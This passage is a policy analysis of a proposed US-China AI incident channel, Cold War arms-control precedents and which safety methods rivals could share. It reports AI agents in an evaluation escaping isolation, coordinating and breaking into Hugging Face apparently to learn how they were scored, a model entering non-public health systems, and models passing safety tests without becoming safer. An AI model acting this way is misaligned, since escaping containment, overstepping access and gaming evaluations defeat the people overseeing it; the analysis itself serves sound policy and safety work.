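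BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's summary, reports that the leaders also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This may be another description of the military understanding. According to the summary, Trump also said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

It is doubtful whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a date, and there appears to be no public report of a session by 5 December. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may count the conversation in Shenzhen as the session. Otherwise, they missed the first deadline they had set themselves.

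Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects tariff cuts and the trade truce to be the main unfinished business. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on the incident channel is more likely to come from the leaders' private meeting than from the summit's joint statement.

### What the channel still lacks

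A duty to report incidents has to answer seven questions. The public record answers almost none of them:

| Question | Public position on 5 December 2026 | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: which events call for a warning? | "Serious" incidents, according to Bessent, with no definition | No |
| Sender: who gives the warning? | The government whose model is involved, according to Bessent, with no agency named | Partly |
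| Recipient: who gets it? | The other government, with no office named | Partly |
| Deadline: how soon? | Promptly, according to Bessent | No |
| Content: what must it include? | Nothing published | No |
| Confidentiality: who else may see it? | Nothing published | No |
| Follow-up: what happens next? | Nothing published | No |

The description of which incidents the channel would cover has also changed. The American proposal in September covered incidents that could threaten national security, while in November Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's models. A model that causes a long hospital shutdown might be a serious incident without threatening national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what the two sides would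 tell each other. Later announcements have done little to clarify either point.

The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents was vague too, but it specified which events required notice and which line the two sides should use to give it. The AI channel is roughly where the hotline was in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a line but had not yet written the memorandum to set it up.

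### Proposals for the missing terms

Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, have published the most detailed design, which they call provisional. They define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused. The event must also endanger people or property enough to require urgent action on a large scale. Slow problems, such as a model whose answers gradually get worse, do not count.

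On the American side, they suggest the State Department, which already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, with engineers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has agreements to test major American companies' models before release. Their Chinese counterparts would be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator. This arrangement is meant to let a warning reach someone who understands it without first going up to the political leadership.

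The substantive negotiations have gone through the US Treasury and a Chinese vice-premier responsible for the economy. These officials can make a deal, but they would be poorly suited to handle an emergency call about a model that has copied itself onto foreign servers. They will eventually have to hand the channel for such calls over to technical staff.

Karson and Koh would make the channel voluntary, and they prefer the word "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" sounds like regulation. Their design has three tiers and draws on an industry group's distinction between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. Messages would be limited to technical facts, on a standard form that officials could adapt from existing databases of AI incidents.

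The channel would not handle hostile acts that one government attributes to another. This would keep accusations out of it, but it may be hard to decide which incidents the rule excludes. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to take the output of American models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the accusation groundless. Karson and Koh count theft by third parties among the shared risks, but the American government is unlikely to accept that description of this dispute.

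They also worry that China might demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has in earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for both governments to see the risk as their own, and they find some evidence that this is happening. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control". In the United States, Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model seems to have made the Trump administration take frontier AI risks more seriously.

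Other proposals address smaller gaps. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures, so that the two sides can establish facts and intentions early. Christopher LaRoche, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the two governments also need to agree on how to respond to a notice, because otherwise one side might still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting by sharing non-sensitive technical information (EconoTimes summarises both).

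Bessent's phrase about a country's own models leaves out a case that Ruhl raised in 2024. Suppose China learns that an advanced model from a company in a third country is behaving strangely and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China might have only minutes to warn Washington, but the channel Bessent described would not cover the warning because the model is not Chinese. It would be sensible to let either side report any dangerous incident it knows about, whoever built the model.

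A sensible reporting deadline would probably have two stages. Engineers rarely know much in the first hours after an incident, and officials who wait for a full explanation will send it too late. A first message could report only that something has happened, that nobody ordered it and that more information will follow. A fuller account could come days later.

Confidentiality may be the hardest term to agree on. A company will hesitate to tell its own government about a failure if the details might reach Chinese competitors, and the Chinese government will hesitate to admit one if the notice might appear in an American newspaper. The two governments could promise to use notices only for safety and not to publish them, but neither could easily check whether the other was complying. The main protection would be to include little information in the first message.

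Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks the alert system is easily achievable but asks whether the governments will use it effectively. Companies also have to take part, and Lim and Kok identify their involvement as another missing element. On 23 September, the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, proposed a global alert system to the UN Security Council, to be set up after states had agreed on small bans and ways to verify them. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared incident reporting. Neither proposal requires companies to report anything to their governments.

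### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been looking for information about how the evaluation was scored. The US–China channel did not exist yet, but the case is a good test of the terms negotiators have discussed since.

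If the channel were voluntary, as Karson and Koh want, the United States would not have had to send a warning. If the two governments made notice compulsory on Bessent's terms, it probably would have had to, because this was a serious incident involving American models. The September wording is less clear, because an attack on one private company may not threaten national security, although hundreds of agents acting together outside their test environment would worry most security officials. Under Karson and Koh's definition, the behaviour was certainly unexpected, but people could disagree about whether it required an urgent, large-scale response.

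China had some stake in the matter because Chinese companies publish their models on Hugging Face, and damage to the site could have affected them and their users. The stake would have been much greater if the agents had broken into a Chinese cloud provider. Chinese investigators would have seen a large attack coming from an American company's computers and would have had to guess whether the US government was responsible.

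The warning would have come from the American government, but OpenAI or Hugging Face would have had to inform the government first. That first step is the weakest. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. Australia is an American ally, but its government did not hear about the incident until September, about three months later, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). A similar delay by the companies would hold up any warning from Washington to Beijing.

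A useful first notice could have been very short. The United States could have told China that an American company's agents had reached outside computers during a test, that nobody had ordered them to, when it began and whether it was over. A rough description of the affected systems would have let Chinese engineers check their own. The notice would have revealed that the company's containment had failed and that its agents could break into a well-known technology firm, but it would not have needed to name the model or describe the method. Hugging Face and the press made the main facts public anyway, so the United States would have given up little by telling Beijing a few days earlier.

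Beijing would also have been more likely to believe that nobody had ordered the intrusion if it had been told before discovering the intrusion itself.

The case also suggests that follow-up can go in both directions. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his team first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open Chinese model instead (Roytburg reports the speech). A Chinese model helped to stop an American AI incident without any arrangement between the two governments.

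### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

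*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that the United States had briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use. It is not publicly known whether Washington also told Beijing in advance.

This was arguably a more important event for China than the Hugging Face break-in, but it fits the idea of an incident badly. No system malfunctioned, escaped or did anything its developers had not wanted. The models found something dangerous while researchers were testing what they could do. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on how negotiators word the trigger:

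| Possible trigger | Hugging Face break-in | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Could threaten national security (American proposal, September) | Unclear | Yes |
| Serious incident involving a country's own models (Bessent, November) | Yes | Unclear |
| Failure, misuse or unexpected behaviour requiring an urgent, large-scale response (Karson and Koh) | Arguable | Probably not |

The American government would be the obvious one to send the warning, since the companies had already informed it. But naming the algorithms would show Chinese codebreakers where to look, and they might find the weaknesses before American networks had replaced the old cryptography. It would also help China protect its own communications, which American intelligence agencies presumably want to read. A general notice would avoid both problems but would be much less useful, because China has its own national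 encryption standards alongside the international ones, and its engineers would not know which were at risk.

Relative gains matter more here than in the Hugging Face case. A warning about runaway agents helps the recipient and somewhat embarrasses the sender, but a detailed warning about cryptography could deprive the sender of an advantage in espionage and might give the recipient one. The United States would probably refuse to send it even if a treaty seemed to require it, just as the Soviet Union kept quiet about the satellites that mistook sunlight for missiles.

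A short notice might still have been worth sending. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. Chinese analysts who saw its message without an explanation could have suspected that the United States had discovered a Chinese break-in or was preparing for a conflict. The American government could have told Beijing that the message was prompted by a research finding, not an attack, and that a public statement would come within days. That would have revealed almost nothing beyond what the companies published on 5 December.

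## Which AI safety methods rivals could share

A shared safety method might prevent an AI incident, whereas a warning comes after something has gone wrong. Some Americans have taken the coded locks on nuclear weapons as a model for such methods. Jason Matheny has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". The podcast Eye on AI (2020) introduced him as the head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a member of the National Security Commission on AI, an American advisory body.

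NSCAI recommended something similar in its 2021 final report. The chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* calls for "proliferation-resistant features" in advanced autonomous weapons, such as a standard way to keep unauthorised people from using them. The commission was willing to consider sharing such features with Russia and China, and cited the nuclear locks. But it was not sure AI had an equivalent, meaning a technology that would make accidental or unauthorised escalation less likely without also making the system much better at fighting.

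### What an AI lock would have to do

The United States could easily tell the Soviet Union about its 1962 warhead locks because the idea was useful to the Soviets and did not make their warheads more destructive. Similarly, an AI safety method would have to be useful to the rival, harmless to the country sharing it, and of little help in building stronger models.

The last test is the hardest for AI safety methods to pass. Engineers could add the first nuclear locks to a finished weapon, but developers build much of a model's safety into it during training, often with the same techniques that make it useful. A model that reliably does what people want is safer, but it is also a better product and more useful for military planning.

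The closest AI equivalent to a lock on a nuclear weapon is probably protection for a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. Encryption and access controls can stop a thief or a rogue employee without making the model more capable. Sharing these methods may still harm the United States, though, because better protection for Chinese weights would also keep out American intelligence agencies.

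A lock also protects only against unauthorised use. OpenAI itself was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a lock on the weights would have been open at the time. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, and no one can control access to the weights once they are published.

No single method does for AI what the lock did for warheads. The candidates differ widely in what they would reveal:

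| Method | What would pass between the parties | What could leak | Contact between engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting formats | A standard form and a definition of an incident | Almost nothing until someone files a report | Very little |
| Risk thresholds | Descriptions of abilities that call for stronger safeguards | What each side fears, and perhaps what its models can nearly do | Some, to agree on meanings |
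| Evaluation methods | Test questions, software and scoring rules | Tricks for drawing out a model's full ability | Moderate |
| Evaluation results | Scores and findings for particular models | Strengths and weak points of unreleased models | Little, if both sides test the same way |
| Security practices | Standards for protecting weights | Gaps in existing defences | Little for a standard, much for installing it |
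| Verification tools | Devices or software for checking a claim | Details of chips and data centres | A great deal |
| Alignment training methods | Training recipes and data | Ways to make models more capable as well as safer | Little for the idea, much for applying it to a frontier model |

Reporting formats pass all the tests, but they are useful only if governments and companies send reports. Thresholds look almost as safe to share. Both countries could agree, without revealing any secrets, that no company should release a model that gives serious help to someone making a biological weapon. But somebody has to test whether a model has crossed the threshold, and if the two countries test differently, the same model could pass in one and fail in the other. An agreement on thresholds therefore quickly leads to discussion of evaluation methods, which are more sensitive.

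Evaluation results can be even more sensitive. A full report of the tests in which Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses would have revealed those weaknesses to a rival.

### The risks of joint research

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the fullest comparison of these risks. It considers four dangers. Joint work could advance the most capable AI for everyone, or it could help the rival more than oneself. It could also expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid, or let a partner do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

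The paper applies these criteria to four areas: verification mechanisms, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. It finds the first two most suitable for cooperation but does not advise against cooperating on the others.

A verification mechanism checks a claim already made, such as how much computing power a training run used. Confirming the figure does not teach either side to train a better model. The two governments also have a good reason to develop the tools jointly, because neither would trust a device that the other had designed alone. The main danger is that inspectors might notice other things during an inspection, such as a data centre's security systems. A partner might also build in a flaw that let it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

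Arms control provides some precedents. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the host country could inspect the aircraft first. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites. The experiment is a better precedent for joint AI research than the locks on nuclear weapons are, because the two sides tried out measuring methods together without having to explain how their warheads worked.

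Protocols are written procedures, such as a company's safety framework or a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly set down what experts on both sides already know, so they reveal little. The political danger is that governments and companies push for international standards that suit their own products. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telecommunications standards that Chinese companies promoted internationally and that China could then impose on foreign firms, though they think such abuse is the exception. They also count standards for protecting model weights as protocols. Countries already agree on common requirements for encryption equipment while keeping their own installations secret.

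Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has many uses. A shared computing cluster could run safety experiments or train a dangerous model. But software for testing models is much less risky to share, and a network of national AI safety institutes has already used platforms from Britain and Singapore in a joint exercise.

Evaluations are difficult to share safely because a good test has to measure the most a model can do. Researchers discovered that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers to many questions. Testers found the trick valuable, and developers have since written it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A rival who received a new trick like this could use it to improve its own models the same day. Tests for false or biased answers are much safer to share than tests for skill at cyber attacks.

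The ranking is a judgment about kinds of research, not a count of what leaked from past projects. All 22 authors gave Western affiliations, and the Chinese government might well find inspectors in its data centres more alarming than a shared test. They also leave the benefits of each area for later work, although an exchange can be harmless because it contains nothing useful.

Another drawback of verification research is that it needs a lot of contact between the two sides. If Ding is right about complex nuclear devices, engineers would have to know and trust each other before they could build verification tools together. AI starts from a better position than the weapons laboratories did, because American and Chinese AI researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Since 2017, China has also supplied more foreign co-authors for American papers on AI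 safety than any other country. But most of those American papers have no foreign co-author, and academics who publish together may know little about what happens inside the leading companies.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international meeting of scientists, cites Bucknall when it names verification, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas where competitors might all gain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds a commercial reason for sharing some safety information: a few well-publicised incidents anywhere could turn people against AI everywhere.

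Other proposals use verification to prepare for limits on AI itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China test verification tools with each other before basing a wider agreement on them. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the two sides exchange the locations of major data centres and updates on what their internal models can do. Each government could then see whether the other was close to something dangerous, but it could also see which side was ahead and use the list of data centres to choose targets. Soviet planners had a similar reason to dislike inspection posts in 1958.

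### RAND's case for talking about procedures

RAND is more cautious about technical work. Its January 2025 commentary recommends that Americans talk to Chinese experts about risk management, red lines and incident reporting, but generally avoid discussing how to engineer safer models.

Safety research often has a second use. A test that measures how well a model attacks computer networks can also help a developer train the model to attack them. Interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings to check that it is safe, has in a few cases given developers ideas for designs that are more efficient but no safer. Such designs are especially valuable to Chinese companies because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

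RAND also compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster. If China could control its models better, it might put them in charge of weapons or important industries while they were still unreliable. The remaining faults would then do more damage than in a laboratory. The same problem arises when a rival receives a nuclear safeguard and then puts more missiles on alert, except that a new use of AI may be harder to see than a new missile.

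RAND accepts that Chinese researchers are good enough to discover most of these methods themselves, but argues that a lead of a few months could still matter, particularly if progress speeds up. Progress has sped up since then, so the argument is stronger now.

But a delay of a few months is also risky. If the withheld method would have prevented a serious failure in China, that failure might harm the United States too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligent system, and suggests that joint safety research might succeed even if other cooperation fails. It recommends bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums as a first step.

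Whether to share a method therefore depends on how much it improves safety and how much it improves capability. A way to detect that a model is deceiving its testers has some commercial value, because customers don't want deceptive models, but most of its value is in preventing accidents. A more efficient way to make a model follow complicated orders mostly improves capability, even if its inventors call it safety work. RAND's rule of avoiding technical subjects is simpler to apply than judging each method. An official who has to defend the decision to Congress may prefer the rule for that reason, but it would also exclude some of the most useful exchanges.

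### Trading technology for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses an arrangement in which a leading country shares useful technology and the country behind it agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind. By contrast, a country that shares a lock for nuclear weapons hopes its rival will use it but asks for nothing in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not making bombs.

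In the model, two states race over a series of rounds. Each round, a state decides whether to pay for research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes a failure that hurts both states. Any discovery by the leader might produce "transformative AI", which ends the race, rewards the winner and harms the loser in every later round. Neither state knows in advance how many discoveries this will take. At the end of each round, the leader can give the other state some of its older discoveries.

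In the model, each discovery is worth a fixed amount per round. A state that has a discovery alone keeps the full amount, and if both states have it, they split the amount equally. In one example, the amount is 0.9. If the leader has made five discoveries and the laggard has the first three of them, the leader earns 3 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.15 per round and the laggard earns 3 × 0.45 = 1.35. If the leader shares one more, it earns 2.7 and the laggard earns 1.8. Sharing moves 0.45 per round from the leader to the laggard and leaves their combined earnings unchanged.

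The leader may still prefer to share, because a laggard that does its own research might win the race and will cause failures in the meantime. So the two can make a pact in which the laggard does no research and the leader hands over an old discovery whenever it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either breaks the pact, both go back to racing and never cooperate again. The laggard saves the cost of research and still learns as fast, on average, as it would have by itself.

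In the same worked example, the pact holds only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard that is one behind would rather race, since it has a good chance of winning. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader expects to win anyway and stops sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

Lower stakes can prevent a pact. If the loser's cost in this example falls from 4 to 1 per round, no gap works, because the leader is no longer worried enough about losing to give anything away. A state that is far enough behind gives up without a pact if ordinary discoveries have low value, but no pact can stop the race if their value is very high.

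In some versions of the model, the pact can survive without perfect monitoring, even where the laggard could do research in secret or the leader could hide its discoveries. Sharing technology can also work where paying the laggard would not. If the leader paid in money, it would pull further ahead each year until it no longer needed to pay, and a laggard that saw this coming would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats.

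Stafford and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical example. The first American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, and from 1967 the superpowers added promises of help with peaceful nuclear technology. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the United States saw this as a bargain, and some studies have found that countries receiving civilian help are more likely to seek weapons. Even so, the promise seems to have been important in persuading many countries to sign.

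The pact proposed in *The IAEA Solution* suits the United States and China poorly at present, because it requires the country that is behind to give up pursuing the most powerful AI, and neither has offered to do so. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required countries without nuclear weapons to forgo them, while both superpowers kept theirs. The pact also assumes that technology the leader has tested is safe for whoever receives it, which is doubtful for AI because a model that behaved well in one country's offices may fail in another country's army.

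The model does not treat safety spending as a separate choice, but it helps show why safety methods are poor bargaining chips. To punish a laggard for cheating, the leader would have to withhold a method that protects both countries, so the threat is not very believable. Countries in such a pact would need to trade capabilities, which RAND wants to keep from China. Safety methods are better suited to sharing without conditions.

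### Publication as a form of disclosure

The simplest way to share a safety method unconditionally is to publish it, as McNaughton in effect did with the locks in 1962. AI companies do this routinely. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, which describes experiments on older versions of Claude, the company's AI model. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents that explain how Anthropic wants Claude to act. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score, but not its results in separate audits.

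The last result may be the most useful one to share with a rival. It shows other developers that a model can learn to pass a safety test without becoming safer in general, and it would hardly help anyone build a more powerful model. The method itself raises the same worry as human-feedback training, because a Chinese company could replace Anthropic's documents with its own to instil quite different values.

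Like McNaughton's speech, the paper needed no negotiation and reached every country at once. But it contains more usable detail, because an AI paper normally explains what the researchers did and how well it worked. A skilled team with its own model could try the idea within weeks.

The speech was better at reassuring a rival than a research paper is, because it described controls on real American weapons. A paper reports an experiment, and Chinese officials cannot tell from it how Anthropic trains its newest models. Anthropic may also stop publishing when a method becomes commercially valuable. If a Chinese developer did adopt Anthropic's approach, outsiders might find that as hard to prove as Soviet use of the American locks.

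### Chinese and American standards

If companies and researchers in both countries read the same papers, their standards might become more alike without any agreement between governments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) provides some evidence of this. It cites an assessment by the AI Frontiers project that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations show "closer convergence with risk evaluations conducted in the U.S. and UK" and use the same methods.

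The same paper reports that Western developers define dangerous capabilities in their safety frameworks and test for them, while Chinese developers acknowledge this practice but had not systematically adopted it by late 2025. By 2024, a think tank under China's industry ministry had collected voluntary safety commitments from a first group of 17 companies. These resemble the commitments other developers made at an international summit in Seoul that year, but a promise to manage serious risks means little until a company says which capabilities it would test for and what result would make it stop.

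The two countries have also built their rules around different institutions. In the United States, frontier AI companies write their own safety frameworks, and some states now require them to publish these. China already has a national system for managing emergencies in four phases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* looks at how the government could fit company frameworks into that system by extending existing generative AI rules to require tests for dangerous capabilities. If China did this, its companies might run much the same tests as American ones but answer to emergency officials for the results.

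China required AI incident reporting before American states did. In January 2025 RAND noted that all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of it and that Americans could learn from China's experience. According to *New York RAISE Act*, which The Paypers published in November 2026, since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours. Reporting is therefore becoming normal in both countries, though even these two states set different deadlines.

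Government support for shared scientific assessments does not seem to be growing in the same way. According to the 2025 Singapore document, 33 governments backed the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence. The figure in the 2026 document is 29. The two figures may be based on different counts, but researchers seem to be agreeing on methods faster than governments are endorsing them.

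If American and Chinese testers separately examined the same model and reached the same conclusion, that would be better evidence of convergence than similar methods, which can still lead to different conclusions. They could run this test now with open-weight Chinese models, which American testers can download without permission. Companies keep the weights of the leading American models private, so a fair exchange would require an American company to give a Chinese institution some form of access.

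## Which Cold War conditions hold for AI

An American company would need a good reason to let a Chinese institution test its private models, and the US government would need one to allow it. During the Cold War, the superpowers had reasons to cooperate on safety because each was exposed to the other's accidents and each government owned the weapons that might cause them. These conditions hold only partly for the United States and China with AI. Some conditions mattered more than others, so counting how many hold today would not show how likely an agreement is.

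Vulnerability is probably the most important condition, and for AI it means two different things. A country can be vulnerable to its rival's nuclear weapons, whatever happens in AI, and it can be vulnerable to AI accidents, including its rival's.

### Vulnerability to nuclear retaliation

The United States and China can each devastate the other with nuclear weapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment calls this a key limit on what even a technologically powerful state can impose on a weaker one. People disagree about whether that limit would survive much more capable AI.

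Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think nuclear deterrence might survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Nuclear weapons are simple devices that are not connected to networks, so an attacker cannot hack them directly, though the systems that carry launch orders may be easier targets. Submarines hide under hundreds of feet of seawater, which limits how far away sensors can detect them. A threatened government could also let more people order a launch, or build a system that launches automatically if its leaders die. Either step would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely, so AI could increase the risk of nuclear accidents even if it never made retaliation impossible.

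Pimpale is less confident in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that deterrence would hold. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of a hit, so they would stop about 24 warheads on average if each interceptor had its own target. Pimpale argues that AI could cut costs enough for a superpower to afford about 100,000 interceptors in space. China also keeps its mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, where a surprise attack could destroy them. But a rival would notice thousands of launches into orbit and have time to disperse its missiles or build more.

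Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, expects AI to help both the side hiding its weapons and the side looking for them. For example, underwater drones could imitate the sound of a missile submarine. Rehman concludes that AI will probably strain deterrence without ending it. However, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), even a false impression that a rival can find one's missiles could undermine deterrence.

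The United States and China are vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons, but they are less willing to accept this than the superpowers were in 1972. That year the superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences, which in practice meant accepting that each could destroy the other. The United States left that treaty in 2002 and has no equivalent with China. Perry World House points to the American plan for a much larger missile defence, called Golden Dome, and to China's nuclear build-up as signs that neither government has fully accepted being vulnerable.

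### Vulnerability to AI accidents

An AI accident in one country can harm the other directly, or the other can mistake it for an attack. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives the examples of an erroneous warning and an unintended cyber operation in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). American and Chinese experts warn that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether a malfunction was an attack (Baptista and Chen, September 2026). This danger is much greater between nuclear powers, because a mistaken response could lead to nuclear war.

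Another company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, which showed that direct harm is possible, but no AI accident has yet done damage comparable to a nuclear explosion. In 1963 people knew what a stray warhead would do to a city, whereas a catastrophic AI accident is still a forecast. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a superintelligent system might escape human control and endanger everyone, including the country that built it, but notes that experts disagree about how likely this is.

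A danger affects policy only if leaders believe in it. Scholars reviewed by Hatz note that AI has had nothing like Hiroshima to make governments agree about the risk. Xiao thinks the views of the US and Chinese governments are converging anyway. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an order and a memorandum on AI security, and in July Xi devoted one of the four parts of a Shanghai speech to AI safety.

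American officials, however, rank this danger below losing to China. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent ranked them this way in June. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com.

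Chinese leaders have some worries about AI that American leaders don't. Lonergan notes that they see AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. A model that spreads forbidden political views could count as a safety failure in Beijing but not in Washington. Each government now seems to accept that the other's AI accidents could hurt it, but there is little sign that either considers this one of its greatest dangers.

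### How the two beliefs change the case for cooperation

A government's reason to cooperate depends on which of the two vulnerabilities it accepts:

| What the government accepts | Its likely reason to cooperate on AI safety |
|---|---|
| Both vulnerabilities | Strong. A lead in AI would not make it safe from its rival, and the rival's accidents could hurt it. |
| Nuclear retaliation only | Limited. It wants to keep AI away from nuclear decisions but gains little from safer models in the rival's companies. |
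| AI accidents only | Mixed. It wants the rival's AI to be safer but may hope to end the danger by winning quickly. |
| Neither | Very weak. It may talk for publicity or in return for something else, such as a trade deal. |

The 2024 statement about human control of nuclear weapons depended only on both governments accepting the first vulnerability. An incident channel makes more sense if they also accept the second.

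A government that expects a decisive lead has the least reason to bargain, because it thinks it can soon dictate terms. Some American statements come close to this view. In September, Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Chinese leaders may be less committed to a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but warns that American talk of a race could push China into one.

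*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple formula to compare the AI race with nuclear deterrence. Let *p* be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* what the attacker loses by acting, whatever the outcome. The strike is worthwhile only if the value of the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − *p*) × *D*) / *p*. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must be worth more than about 12 when the chance of success is 90%, but more than 910 when it is 10%. Waiting is therefore more attractive when the enemy can retaliate.

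In the paper's AGI race, the winner dominates the loser completely and faces no retaliation. A country that holds back gets almost nothing and does not make a catastrophe less likely, because its rival carries on. Both countries therefore have a reason to race even though they share the risk.

Goldstein and Salib challenge the assumption that the winner of an AI race would dominate completely. If nuclear deterrence survives, the loser can still defend its own territory, although the winner may prevail in conflicts elsewhere that are not worth a nuclear war.

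Even if winning the AI race would let a country dominate, an accident could still harm it before it won. If a country can't reduce the danger by stopping its own work, making its rival's work safer becomes more valuable. How much it should give up to do this depends on how bad an accident would be compared with losing the race.

Suppose a leading country values winning the AI race at 1 and losing at 0. There is a 10% chance that its rival's AI ruins both countries before the race ends. Otherwise, the leader has a 70% chance of winning. If ruin also counts as 0, the race is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 to the leader. A shared safeguard that halves the risk from the rival's AI would then be worthwhile only if that 70% chance stayed above 66%. If ruin counts as −10, the safeguard would be worthwhile even if the chance fell to 14%.

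The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who agree about the risk can still disagree about cooperation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning that officials might reason as some did in the Cold War, when the slogan "Better dead than Red" meant that defeat was worse than risking nuclear war.

### Whether anyone can recognise the dangerous event

Critics of the nuclear comparison often say that AI progress is too hard to observe. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the test on paper filters. Rehman expects no equivalent evidence when a country first builds superintelligence, and notes that some American officials doubted even the evidence of 1949. Publicly released models can also surprise people. Xiao describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close the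 Chinese model Kimi K3 came to American ones.

The objection is strong against a limit on AI capabilities. One reply, which Hatz attributes to a 2023 study by Baker, is to monitor the specialised chips that training requires, since they are physical objects. The objection matters less for incident reports, because a government can announce an accident without revealing how advanced its models are. But if the accident stays inside a company, the other government may have no way to find out about it.

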